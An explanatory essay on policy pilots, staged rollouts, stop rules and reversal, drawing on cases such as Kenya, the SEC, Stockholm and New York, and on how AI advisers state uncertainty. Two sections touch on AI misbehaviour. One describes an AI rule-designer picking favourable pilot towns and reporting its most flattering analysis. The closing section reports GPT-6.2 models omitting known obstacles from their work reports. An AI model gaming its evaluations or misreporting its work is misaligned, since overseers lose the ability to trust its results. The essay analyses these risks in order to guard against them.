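A capable organisation may run a pilot well and then hand the reform to a less capable one. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) compared a charity and the government running the same reform at the same time in 192 state primary schools. The charity, World Vision, placed an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract in 64 schools, the Kenyan government did the same in another 64 under identical contracts, and the other 64 received no extra teacher. The charity's teachers raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations, while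 the government's had no measurable effect.

Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. The teachers hired by the government waited longer for their pay. The national teachers' union was also demanding permanent jobs for them, which may have weakened their belief that keeping the job depended on good work. Bold and colleagues regard these explanations as tentative. If World Vision had run the whole pilot, the results would have supported a national policy that the government could not carry out.

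The results came too late to affect the decision anyway. The pilot began in June 2010, and that October political pressure led the ministry to hire 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The ministry did not adopt the version that later did best, which combined higher pay with training for parents' committees to oversee the teacher. Test scores rose by 0.4 standard deviations under that version, though only 16 schools tried it. A pilot is a waste of money if the minister would go ahead whatever the results.

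Published trials also inflate expectations. A nudge is a small change in how a government presents a choice, such as a reworded letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared all 126 trials by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

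Much of this gap comes from small trials and selective publication. Suppose a nudge really adds 1.4 points, and a small trial measures it with a standard error of 3 points. The trial's estimate has to reach about 5.9 points to be statistically significant. If journals print only significant results, every success they report for this nudge will be at least four times the true effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication, made worse by low statistical power, explains about 70% of the gap, and that differences in the kinds of nudge tested explain most of the rest.

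An authority that bases its sample size on the published effect of 8.7 points will therefore run a pilot far too small to detect an effect of 1.4 points. People who have run similar schemes may offer better estimates. In the working paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) found that most forecasters overestimated the nudge units' effects, but that people who worked on nudges were almost perfectly calibrated.

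Officials can also choose places where a policy is likely to succeed. For decades, China's central government has tried out policies in selected localities before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) reconstructed 633 of these experiments between 1980 and 2020 from 19,812 government documents. More than 80% took place in localities that were richer than the rest. Incentives within the government, such as local politicians' hopes of promotion, accounted for nearly half of this bias.

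Local governments also spent almost 5% more on the relevant policy area while an experiment was running, but not when the policy later went national. Wang and Yang also found that when a locality received unexpected income from land sales during an experiment, the central government was more likely to adopt the policy, even though the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's quality. When policies did go national, they worked better in places that resembled the test sites. The published version, Wang and Yang (2025), describes the central government as "not fully sophisticated" in how it reads the results.

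Giving the central government more control might not help. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026), a later study of millions of Chinese policy documents, reports that a shift towards central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost. Choosing the sites by lottery and giving each a fixed budget would remove most of the bias and still let localities propose policies.

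### Two pilots on American stock exchanges

A tick is the smallest amount by which traders can change a share's price. American exchanges cut it to one cent in 2000 and 2001, and far fewer companies joined the stock market in the following years. Some people argued that the smaller tick was to blame because it had reduced the profits of market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell a share, and so given them less reason to promote small companies. In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, ordered a trial of a five-cent tick for small companies.

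Rosenblatt Securities' *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018) describes the pilot's design. The organisers found 2,399 suitable stocks and sorted them by company size, share price and trading volume. They drew three test groups of 400 and left the rest as a control group. After six months of data collection, the new rules ran for two years from October 2016. Traders had to quote prices in five-cent steps in all three test groups. In two of the groups they also had to trade in five-cent steps, with some exceptions. In one of those two, a further rule limited how far traders could match the exchanges' best prices when trading elsewhere. Adding one rule at a time let analysts estimate each rule's effect.

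The table shows how the averages changed from before the pilot to the pilot period:

| Group | Shares available at the best price | Gap between best buying and selling prices | Daily trading volume | Share of trading away from exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | +25% | +1% | +20% | +1.8 points |
| Five-cent quotes | +335% | +14% | −3% | +7.5 points |
| Five-cent quotes and trades | +369% | +14% | +8% | +6.6 points |
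| Five-cent quotes and trades, with limits on matching | +471% | +24% | +18% | −4.9 points |

Without a control group, the SEC might have counted an 18% rise in trading under the strictest rules as a success, but trading rose slightly more in stocks whose rules had not changed. The wider gap between buying and selling prices costs investors money, though the effect varied between stocks. Under the first set of rules, the gap nearly tripled for stocks where it had been very small and fell by 17% where it had been around ten cents or more. A wider tick might therefore suit some stocks, but that would need its own test.

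Behaviour kept changing during the pilot, in ways that a three-month pilot would have missed. The number of shares on offer under the strictest rules kept rising relative to the other groups, possibly because market makers slowly gained confidence that the rules protected them.

The pilot could not settle the question that prompted it, because it covered companies whose shares were already trading. It also lasted only two years, and a company deciding whether to join the market cares about rules that will last longer than that. The indirect evidence was discouraging. The average number of market makers per stock did not rise, although their profits did. *Does the Tick Size Affect Stock Prices?*, by SEC economists Pachare and Rainer (2018), found that share prices did not react when investors learned which group each stock was in.

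The one-cent tick returned in October 2018. The Wall Street Journal, citing a study by the trading firm Pragma Securities, reported that the pilot had cost investors $300 million, according to MFDF's *SEC Ends Tick Size Pilot Program, Study Assails Cost, Effectiveness* (2018).

The analysis had two weaknesses. First, the exchanges and their industry regulator hired Rosenblatt more than a year after the pilot began, and the exchanges stood to gain from the limits on matching, which brought them more trade. Second, the list of stocks that dropped out includes 47 from the test groups whose price had fallen below a dollar, but none from the control group for that reason, so the groups were slightly less alike at the end than at the start.

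The second pilot never began. Many exchanges charge the trader who accepts an offer and pay part of that fee, as a rebate, to the broker who posted it. Critics argue that rebates lead brokers to send orders wherever they earn the most, even if their customers get a worse deal. Defenders reply that rebates encourage better offers. In December 2018 the SEC decided to test these claims on 1,460 stocks. For half, it would cut the maximum fee from 0.3 to 0.1 cents a share, and for the other half it would ban rebates. Many companies had written to object and asked to opt out.

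The exchanges sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the plan down in *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020). The court said the SEC had taken no position on whether rebates caused a problem and had proposed no rule to fix one. The SEC wanted to "shock the market" and study the data, and the court held that Congress had not given it the power to impose large costs for that purpose. The plan also covered only exchanges, which handled about two-thirds of trading. Orders could have moved to venues outside the pilot, so the SEC would have learned less about the effects of a rule that applied everywhere.

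Sherry (2020) reports that one of the judges thought the SEC did have the power to run experimental pilots without specific permission from Congress, but agreed that the agency had to say more about the problem and how the rule would help. The ruling concerns one agency and one law. Other authorities can lower the same risk by naming the problem, proposing the rule they would adopt and stating in advance what result would persuade them to adopt it, all of which a good pilot plan includes anyway.

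### When an AI system designed the rules

Whoever proposes new rules, whether a person or an AI system, should not choose the pilot's sites, outcomes or analysis. An AI system may be much better than a person at finding the conditions in which its own rules look good. If people ask it for rules that will do well in a pilot and let it pick the towns, picking favourable towns is part of the task, so it needs no separate motive like a Chinese official's hope of promotion.

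Suppose employment is about to rise by 4 points in 50 of a country's 100 towns and stay level in the others, whatever the government does. An AI system that can identify the towns where employment will rise picks ten of them for its pilot. Employment in the other 90 towns rises by an average of 1.8 points, so a reform that does nothing appears to add 2.2 points. If the authority chooses the ten towns at random instead, the expected difference is zero, however well the system can forecast.

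The authority itself should choose which outcomes to measure, and include some that the AI system did not optimise. The AI-written rule for budget voting scored well on satisfaction and fairness, so a city that pilots it should also count how many backers split their projects. An AI system can try thousands of analyses in an afternoon and report the most favourable one, so the authority should have a separate team write the code that calculates the main result before the pilot starts, and store a dated copy.

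If officials let the system revise its rules as results come in, the earlier data will apply only to the old rules, and the revised version will need a new comparison. Some AI systems would keep adjusting the rules after adoption, as the planner in the tax simulations did each year. The authority would then be testing the system itself, so it should use the same version of the system throughout the pilot and limit how far the system may change any rule.

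The designer can still help by predicting where its rules are most likely to fail. The authority can then hold a separate lottery among those places, so that some of them are certain to get the new rules.

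## Extending the change in stages and reversing it

After a successful pilot, most people still live under the old rules. The authority has to decide whether to extend the new rules to everyone at once or in stages, and how to keep them reversible as it does.

### What an early step is worth

In the 1990s the governments of Eastern Europe had to choose between moving to a market economy all at once or gradually. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled this choice for a government that does not know how its reforms will turn out. They found that a gradual package may be easier to start, because the first step reveals something about the results while it is still easy to go back. People who doubt the reform therefore have less reason to block it.

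Suppose a reform has a 60% chance of gaining the public 100 a year and a 40% chance of losing it 120 a year. The expected gain is 12 a year, so a government that adopts the reform irreversibly can expect to gain 120 over ten years.

Now suppose the government first tries the reform at one-tenth scale for a year and learns from the trial whether it works. The trial year is worth 1.2 on average. If the reform works, the government extends it and gains 900 over the other nine years; if not, the government drops it. The expected gain is 1.2 + 0.6 × 900, or about 541.

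The government could also adopt the reform in full and, if it fails, reverse it after a year at a cost of R. This is worth 12 + 540 − 0.4R, or 552 − 0.4R, which beats the small trial only if R is below 27. If R is above 1,080, the government would do better to keep a bad reform than to reverse it, and the expected gain is again 120.

The better choice also depends on the probability of success. If it is 90%, full adoption beats the trial whenever R is below 702. A government with good evidence that the change will work and an easy way to reverse it can therefore reasonably skip the trial.

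A trial that gives the wrong result one time in five is worth only 347, because the government sometimes drops a good reform, which loses 108 on average, and sometimes extends a bad one, which loses 86. A four-year trial that guaranteed the right result would be worth slightly more, at 365. A trial with 80% power misses one in five real improvements, and a trial with too few towns misses more.

*Gradualism versus Big Bang* simulated economic growth under gradual and rapid reform, using earlier estimates from the former communist countries. Even a fairly small chance of reversal favoured gradual reform. These countries differed in much besides the speed of their reforms, so the result is better evidence that the risk of reversal favours gradual reform than of how much it does.

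### When half a reform is worse than none

Some reforms fail when introduced in stages, although they would work if introduced in full. *The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) models a planned economy that frees some of its markets, as the Soviet Union did from 1988. Producers can sell to private firms at any price, but to state firms only at the official price.

Suppose a load of timber is worth 30 to the state railway and 20 to a private furniture maker, and the official price is 10. Under the old plan, the sawmill has to supply the railway. A partial reform then lets the sawmill sell to private buyers at any price, but the railway can still pay only 10. The furniture maker offers 12 and gets the timber, so the country loses 10 in value on every load. If the government also lets the railway pay what it likes, the railway outbids the furniture maker. California's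 electricity market had a related fault, because wholesale prices were free while retail prices were fixed.

A small trial of such a reform looks bad no matter how good the full version would be. In the ten-year example, a government that relied on the trial would always drop the reform and gain nothing, whereas adopting the reform without a trial is worth 120.

The authority can recognise these cases by writing out the rules as they would stand at each stage and imagining that the stage is permanent. It should then ask what people could gain by moving goods, money or themselves between the old rules and the new. It should also check whether any part of the rules depends on something introduced later, or works only if everyone follows it, as with Sweden's switch to driving on the right.

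The authority can often solve the problem by dividing the reform differently. The government could free all timber prices in one remote region, or require the sawmill to keep supplying its old quota to the railway and free only what it produces beyond that. Murphy and colleagues' argument is theoretical, so it can't show how often partial reforms go wrong in this way. Anyone who wants to skip the stages should have to identify which stage would fail and explain why.

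### Choosing the order and the size of the steps

Suppose the tax office's new filing system did well in its pilot, and the office now wants to extend it nationwide. In a stepped-wedge rollout, the office draws lots to decide when each group of towns switches. Every town eventually gets the new system, and at each step the towns still waiting serve as the comparison group. India's randomised rollout of payment cards used the same idea.

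In this example, 50% of traders file on time at the start. That share rises by 2 points a year everywhere for reasons unrelated to the new system, and the new system adds 5 points.

| Year | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 57% (new system) | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 59% (new system) | 59% (new system) | 54% |
| 3 | 61% (new system) | 61% (new system) | 61% (new system) |

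In years 1 and 2, comparing towns with and without the new system gives the correct gap of 5 points. An analyst who averaged all the figures for each system would find a gap of more than 8 points, because most of the figures for the new system come from later years. By year 3 the office has no towns left on the old system for comparison, so it should settle its most important questions before the last group switches.

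Comparing two groups that have both switched can also mislead. Suppose accountants in group A find a loophole, and the gain there shrinks from 5 points to 2 in year 2. Group A falls from 57% to 56% while group B, which has just switched, rises from 52% to 59%. Subtracting group A's change from group B's would suggest that group B gained 8 points from the new system. The office should compare each group only with towns that are still waiting. It should also report results by how long a town has had the new system, since a shrinking gain may mean that people are learning to game it.

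Drawing lots conflicts with some political advice. Dewatripont and Roland concluded that a government should begin with reforms that build support for later ones, which means starting where people will gain most. This may prevent the reform from being abandoned, but it makes the early results better than the later ones will be. An authority that needs early supporters can choose the first group for that purpose and leave it out of the main comparison.

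A step should be large enough to reveal problems that appear only at scale, such as a jammed helpline, and small enough that the authority could afford to put things right. If the new system could cost each trader at most £50, and the office has set aside £10 million for compensation, the next step should add no more than 200,000 traders. Extending the change to 10%, 30% and then 100% of the country is less cautious than it sounds, because the last step exposes 70% of the country at once.

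If an AI system designed the rules and a result falls outside the range the system forecast for that step, the authority should delay the next step until someone has explained why.

### Stop rules, expiry dates and a way back

A stop rule has to specify the measure, the level that triggers a stop, the person who acts and what that person must do. Suppose 1% of traders normally get a wrong tax bill each month, and this figure varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If the office stops whenever the figure passes 2%, it has about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm in three years, assuming each month varies independently. If it waits for two bad months in a row, that chance falls to about 0.1%, but a real fault does damage for another month. The office could therefore pause the rollout after one bad month and return to the old system after two in a row.

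An expiry date ends the new rules on a fixed day unless the legislature renews them. This means the reform's supporters have to make the case for keeping it, so the date should fall after the main results are due. Expiry dates also discourage people from adapting to the new rules, as a pilot's known end date does. They offer no protection if legislators routinely renew everything in a single vote.

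Reversing the change also depends on how much of the old system remains. Suppose a reversal would cost 200 if the office had closed the old system, but 50 if it had kept some of the staff and software. If there is a 40% chance of a reversal, keeping that staff and software is worth up to 0.4 × 150, or 60. The office should also keep collecting its old statistics under the old definitions, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether the new system is better.

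### Stockholm's trial

Stockholm tested a charge on driving into and out of the city centre for seven months in 2006 and then switched it off. According to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014), the Social Democrats had promised not to introduce road tolls but then agreed to a trial in return for the Green party's support. Opponents demanded a referendum, which they expected to win, and the city held it after the trial.

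Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (about €1 to €2), depending on the time of day, each time they passed one of 18 points around the centre. The city aimed to cut traffic past these points by 10% to 15%, and it fell by about 22%. Delays on the main roads fell by a third in the morning peak and by half in the afternoon.

When the trial ended on 31 July, traffic rebounded but stayed 5% to 10% below its 2005 level. It fell again when the charge returned in August 2007. Traffic into the centre had been stable for about 15 years before the trial. The charge had no randomised comparison group, but few other causes could have started, stopped and started again at the same times.

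In the September referendum, 53% voted to keep the charge. Only 34% had supported it just before the trial, so voters would probably have rejected it in an earlier referendum. By late 2013 support had reached 72%.

This rise in support is weaker evidence that the charge was a good idea than the traffic counts are. Support followed the same pattern among people without cars, who neither paid the charge nor saved time driving. Eliasson suggests that some people accept what is already in place. Holding a vote after a trial instead of before it may therefore shift support from the old rules to the new ones.

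Drivers also did not notice about three-quarters of the fall in their own trips. A survey that asked them how they had adapted would therefore have missed most of the effect.

The charge kept working, but people adapted to one of its exemptions. Cars that could run on alternative fuels paid nothing, even if their owners filled them with petrol. The share of such cars rose from 3% in 2006 to 15% in 2009, partly because of other incentives. The government ended the exemption for newly sold cars in 2009 and for all cars in 2012, which gave existing owners three years' notice. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, found that the charge's effect still grew slightly over the first five years, after allowing for outside causes.

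### New York's charge

New York began charging drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street on 5 January 2025. The state had authorised the charge in 2019. The governor paused it in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, then revived it at a lower rate. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's public transport, receives the money. Cars pay $9 at peak times until the end of 2027, $12 from 2028 and the full $15 from 2031, according to MTA (2024).

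New York could not sensibly charge drivers one street at a time, so it is raising the price in stages. The increases are set by date, regardless of results. When the charge rises to $12 in 2028, the city will have seen how drivers respond to no charge and to $9, but not to $12. Three years is long enough to learn a great deal, but the city can act on what it learns only if somebody has the power to change the next increase.

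According to the MTA, the state expected 10% fewer vehicles to enter the zone. The MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026) reports that 11% fewer entered in the first year, or 27 million fewer vehicles. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) found from the MTA's open data that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were another 3.4% below the same period of 2025. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and other hired cars, which can pay a smaller charge per trip, rose by 2%. Taxis and other hired cars already make up more than a third of entries, so the MTA should watch them as Stockholm had to watch its exempt cars.

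The evidence on speed is harder to interpret. The MTA's first evaluation found traffic 4.6% faster than a year earlier, according to CiTTi Magazine. But SparkyData points out that the city's indicator, based on yellow taxis, fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) uses Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted mix of other large American cities, and estimates that the charge made traffic in the zone 11% faster than it would otherwise have been.

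A stop rule based on taxi speeds might have ended the charge, but one based on Cook and colleagues' estimate would not have. Their estimate is the best guide to the charge's effect, because the other two figures also include the effects of everything else that changed in the city. An authority writing a stop rule should therefore choose what to compare the results with as carefully as it chooses the threshold.

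Cook and colleagues also found that the gain in speed fell from 15% in the first four months to 10% after that. They think it fell because some drivers returned once the roads were clear. An evaluation that stopped in April would have overstated the lasting effect by half.

Before New York launched congestion pricing, most economists in one survey were unsure whether traffic would get worse just outside the zone. After the launch, speeds there rose by an average of 6.4% on the roads that drivers to the zone use most. Planners had projected dirtier air near some highways, such as the Cross Bronx Expressway, but the city's health department found no increase in pollution (Warren, 2026, *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*).

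The promised improvement in air quality did not appear either. On the charge's first anniversary, its sponsors announced that pollution in the zone had fallen by 22%. Seven months later, the NYC Health Department concluded in *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* that the charge had made no difference to the city's air. The department used a full year of data, which it said makes it easier to separate the effect of the charge from those of weather, heating and construction. Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect on fine particles.

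### Why reversal often fails

The federal government has so far failed to end New York's charge. It had approved the charge under the Value Pricing Pilot Program, but the agreement contains no procedure for withdrawing that approval, according to *Trump DOJ scrambles for new excuse after judge’s 'breathtaking' rebuke* (Yemi). In March 2026 a judge ruled the attempt unlawful. The government appealed in June, and *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026) reports that it was still trying to end the charge in November. A week after that report, the government offered $100 million in grants for traffic schemes in other cities, including charges like New York's, according to *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026).

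The missing procedure has protected the charge from a change of president, which its supporters may welcome, but it also means that nobody agreed beforehand what result would justify ending the charge. Naming that result in the original agreement would guard against arbitrary reversal and still allow the charge to be ended if it failed.

New York has also made reversal expensive by borrowing against future tolls, which Nessen reports now back billions of dollars in bonds for public transport. If the charge ended, the MTA would need other money to pay its lenders. Stockholm also committed its revenue, but only after the trial and the referendum, when the government assigned it to a new bypass as part of a ten-year transport package worth about €10 billion. After that, no party proposed abolishing the charge.

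An authority should not borrow against a reform's revenue, or promise that revenue to anyone, before the main results are in, because lenders and recipients will then defend the reform even if it works badly.

Dewatripont and Roland (1993) argue, in an earlier version of *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty*, that introducing a reform gradually can also make it harder to reverse later. When a government changes everything at once, firms may delay investing until they see whether the reform will last. Under a gradual reform they may have less to gain by waiting, so they invest sooner and then have something to lose if the government reverses it. This is welcome if the reform is good, but the reform may be easy to reverse only during the first steps.

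The skills needed to run the old system also disappear. If a fifth of the staff who have them leave each year and the office doesn't replace them, only about half remain after three years. The public's routines change too. Eliasson notes that each year 20% to 25% of Stockholm's workers change jobs or start work, and 15% to 20% of residents move. After a few years, many people affected by a reversal would have no old routine to return to.

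Officials may also refuse to reverse a reform because they have already spent so much on it. Suppose a reform loses 120 a year, has nine years left to run and would cost 200 to reverse. Reversing it saves 880, whether the government has spent 10 or 1,000 on it. The officials who approved the spending may find this hard to accept, so someone else should apply the stop rule.

### The cost of delay

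Every extra year of testing costs the people whom a good reform would help. In the ten-year example, a year at one-tenth scale forgoes 90 if the reform works. Suppose the trial gives the wrong answer 20% of the time after one year, and each further year halves this error:

| Length of trial | Chance of a wrong answer | Expected gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 20% | 347 |
| Two years | 10% | 396 |
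| Three years | 5% | 386 |

It is worth running the trial for a second year but not a third, although a third year would make the answer more reliable. An authority can do this calculation with its own rough figures before it agrees to extend a trial.

Delay also causes harm that a trial does not measure. When the governor paused New York's charge in 2024, work also stopped on major transit contracts, including a subway extension and accessibility improvements at stations. The MTA restarted the work when the charge was revived, but passengers who needed accessible stations had waited months longer. Earlier plans to charge drivers in Manhattan had failed in 1977, 1987 and 2008.

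The people who lose from delay often don't know it, so they put little pressure on the government. Cook and colleagues found that most of the total benefit to New York's drivers came from small savings on trips that never entered the zone and so weren't charged. Few of those drivers would have campaigned for a charge in Manhattan, whereas anyone who drove there every day knew what it would cost them. A minister who hears mainly from the people a reform would charge should ask for an estimate of how much everyone else loses with each year of delay.

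## How an AI adviser should state what it does not know

A minister can judge whether another year of testing is worthwhile only if the adviser makes clear how uncertain the forecast is. Policy analysts often don't. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2010) criticises exact forecasts that depend on unsupported assumptions. Manski uses "incredible" literally, to mean that the certainty is not believable. The probation ministry's forecast that reoffending would fall by 3.7 percentage points is an example, because the ministry had not completed a pilot.

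Such forecasts arise in several ways. Sometimes everyone accepts a figure by convention, whether or not it is true. Sometimes analysts start from different assumptions and give contradictory but equally confident answers. Manski also warns against mixing science with advocacy, and against wishful extrapolation, such as assuming that the Kenyan government's teachers would do as well as World Vision's. *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* (Manski 2019) found that exact predictions were still routine and statements of uncertainty rare.

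In *The lure of incredible certitude* (2018), Manski argues that policymakers who believe an exact forecast will not see the value of further research. If an adviser had wrongly reported that the reform in the earlier ten-year example was certain to succeed, a trial would have seemed only to delay it. The government would then have adopted the reform at once and irreversibly, and given up most of the gain it could have expected from running a trial first.

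### What the data show without assumptions

Manski's alternative is to start with what the data show on their own and add assumptions one at a time. Suppose 1,000 traders take part in a pilot of the new filing system, and at the end the tax office can trace only 700 of them. Of those 700, 420 (60%) filed on time. The rate for all 1,000 must then lie between 42%, if none of the other 300 filed on time, and 72%, if all of them did. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the width of this range, 30 points, equals the share of traders who are missing.

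Each further assumption narrows the range but gives critics something new to dispute:

| Assumption about the missing traders | On-time rate for all 1,000 | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% to 72% | – |
| They filed on time no more often than the others | 42% to 60% | Some may have filed early and then moved away |
| They also filed on time at least half as often as the others | 51% to 60% | Many may have gone out of business |
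| They filed on time exactly as often as the others | 60% | People who file late may also be harder to trace |

An analyst who reports 60% has made the strongest assumption in the table, often without stating it. Manski argues that the ranges show that stronger findings need stronger assumptions.

The office could also narrow the range by choosing 60 of the missing traders at random and tracking down all of them. If 24 of the 60 had filed on time, the rate for all 1,000 would probably be between 51% and 57%. That range is narrower than those in the second and third rows of the table, and the office would not have to assume anything about why the traders went missing.

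Ranges for the effect of a reform are wider, because nobody can observe the same person under both sets of rules. Suppose half of all traders volunteer for the new system, and 60% of them file on time, compared with 50% of those who stay on the old one. If every trader used the new system, the on-time rate could be from 30% to 80%, because nobody knows how the other half would behave under it. If every trader used the old system, the rate could be from 25% to 75%, because nobody knows how the volunteers would behave under that one. The effect of the new system therefore lies between a fall of 45 percentage points and a rise of 55.

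*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that, without further assumptions, the range for the average effect on a yes-or-no outcome like this one is always 100 percentage points wide. It adds that such ranges often include zero, and that the statistician Cochran tried them on surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were so conservative. Assigning the pilot by lottery removes most of this uncertainty.

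The same method can show how uncertainty grows as new rules differ more from the old ones. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies it to the rules academic conferences use to assign papers to reviewers. A new rule may produce pairings that the old rule never made, so there are no data on them. The paper fills in each missing score first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest.

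Suppose reviewers rate their own expertise on each paper from 1 to 5, and the average is 4 for the pairings that the old and new rules both produce. If 20% of the new rule's pairings never occurred under the old rule, the new rule's average lies between 3.4 and 4.2. If 80% never did, it lies between 1.6 and 4.8. These ranges assume that a reviewer would rate their expertise on a given paper the same under either rule. The uncertainty is larger if people change their behaviour in response to the rules.

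An adviser who reports only such ranges leaves out useful evidence. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that two sets of data can give the same range for the average effect, although one contains strong evidence that a particular group gained and the other contains none. In the French counselling trial, for example, that group would be the people who enrolled because of the offer. The paper recommends reporting both the range for everyone and the best estimate for that group.

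### What a recommendation should contain

A sound recommendation to redesign an institution includes:

1. what somebody has proved, measured, simulated or only guessed
2. a range for each main outcome, with the chance that the result will fall inside it
3. the closest case that anyone has tried, and how the proposal differs from it
4. how people might game the rules
5. what result would show that the advice was wrong, and when that result is due
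6. the cheapest test that could change the recommendation
7. the risks of keeping the old rules.

The first item needs some care, because a forecast is only as reliable as its weakest part. Suppose a proof shows that honest bidding is best in an auction, and a simulation of honest bidders gives a revenue of £50 million. The £50 million is a simulated figure, or a guess if the adviser guessed how many bidders would take part.

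The sixth item rules out tests that would leave the recommendation the same whatever they found.

Suppose an AI adviser has studied the new filing system, which the office would adopt if it raised on-time filing by 5 percentage points. A bad version of its advice might read:

> The new system will raise on-time filing by 7 percentage points. Extensive modelling and a formal proof confirm that the design is robust. The office should adopt it nationally next April. As with any reform, actual results may vary.

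A better version uses the same evidence:

> The office should pilot the system in 86 towns, with another 86 for comparison, before deciding on national adoption. After two filing seasons, the change in on-time filing has an 80% chance of being between −1 and +8 percentage points, and about a one in three chance of reaching the 5-point rise the office wants. This forecast is a judgement based mainly on one measured case, a neighbouring country where a similar system added 4 points, but banks there fill in part of the return. A simulation gave a rise of 7 points, but nobody has compared its earlier forecasts with real results. A computer-checked proof shows that the system cannot bill a trader twice for one return, but it does not cover errors in the data. Traders could send an unfinished return by the deadline and correct it later, so the office should count only complete returns. A fall of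 more than 1 point after two seasons would count strongly against this forecast. The cheapest useful test is to ask 200 randomly chosen traders to fill in the form, which would take a month. If fewer than half can finish it, the office should redesign the form before the pilot. If the office keeps the old system, about half of traders will probably keep filing late, and the supplier will stop maintaining the software in three years.

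The bad version presents the simulation's figure as the result. It also mentions the proof but not what it proves, so a reader may think the proof rules out gaming. Its final sentence is true of every reform and gives the office no reason to do anything differently. The better version is much longer, but an official who reads only the first two sentences still knows what to do and how uncertain the result is.

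### When somebody wants a single number

A finance ministry has to enter one figure in its budget, and if an adviser refuses to supply one, somebody else probably will. The right figure depends on its use. Suppose a reform has a 10% chance of losing £20 million, a 60% chance of gaining £5 million and a 30% chance of gaining £20 million. The most likely result is a gain of £5 million, but the average, which suits a budget that covers many reforms, is a gain of £7 million. A reserve to cover the worst case would need £20 million. The adviser should give the figure that fits the purpose, say which one it is and give the range of possible results alongside it.

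The range of estimates doesn't always affect the decision. In the ten-year example, failure would do slightly more harm than success would do good, so permanent adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 55%. If reasonable assumptions put the chance anywhere between 60% and 75%, the government can adopt the reform without settling which assumption is right. But a range of 45% to 65% includes the threshold, so the minister needs to know what causes the disagreement.

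In research on how the public reacts to numerical ranges, people who saw one became less confident in the number, as they should, but did not lose trust in whoever had reported it. Officials who fear losing public trust by looking unsure therefore have little reason to demand that an adviser leave the range out.

Hedging can also make advice useless. An adviser who forecasts a change of between −50 and +50 points in on-time filing will almost certainly be right, but the office already knew that. Vague words such as "may" and "could" have the same fault, because no result can contradict them. A good test of a caveat is whether the official would act differently without it. In the better version of the advice, the warning about unfinished returns changes what the office counts.

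Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated how often language models' answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the extra length did not make them more accurate. An official can guard against this by reading the ranges and evidence labels before the argument for the proposal.

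### How often present systems guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks them factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. When the firm introduced the test, only four of 40 models scored above 0, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026 the best score was 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

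A model that knows more can still guess when it does not know an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in September, answering 67% of questions correctly, but its index score was 43. The index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so the model answered about 24% of questions wrongly. It therefore guessed on nearly three-quarters of the questions it did not answer correctly.

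The firm's tests in October and November found large differences between newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon on 11% and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%. How often a model guesses can matter more than how much it knows. Suppose one model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers only 50 correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest. An official would get about 24 wrong answers from the first model and two from the second.

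An authority should look at a model's accuracy as well as its rate of guessing, because any model can achieve a low rate by declining almost every question it is unsure of. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The test covers facts, which are easier to check than forecasts. Most of the models in Vivalt's test of policy forecasts gave reliable ranges, perhaps because the instructions asked for a range, so an authority should ask for one every time.

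Developers' own figures may be harder to use. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" of its internal test for made-up answers and did not state how many questions the test contained. The number matters because a model that makes up answers to 5% of the questions could easily have a true rate above 15% if the test has 40 questions, but the true rate is almost certainly below 6% if the test has 4,000.

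### What AI systems leave out of their reports

An adviser can mislead without saying anything false. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Such an obstacle might be a missing file that the model needed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding tool, substantially reduce these omissions.

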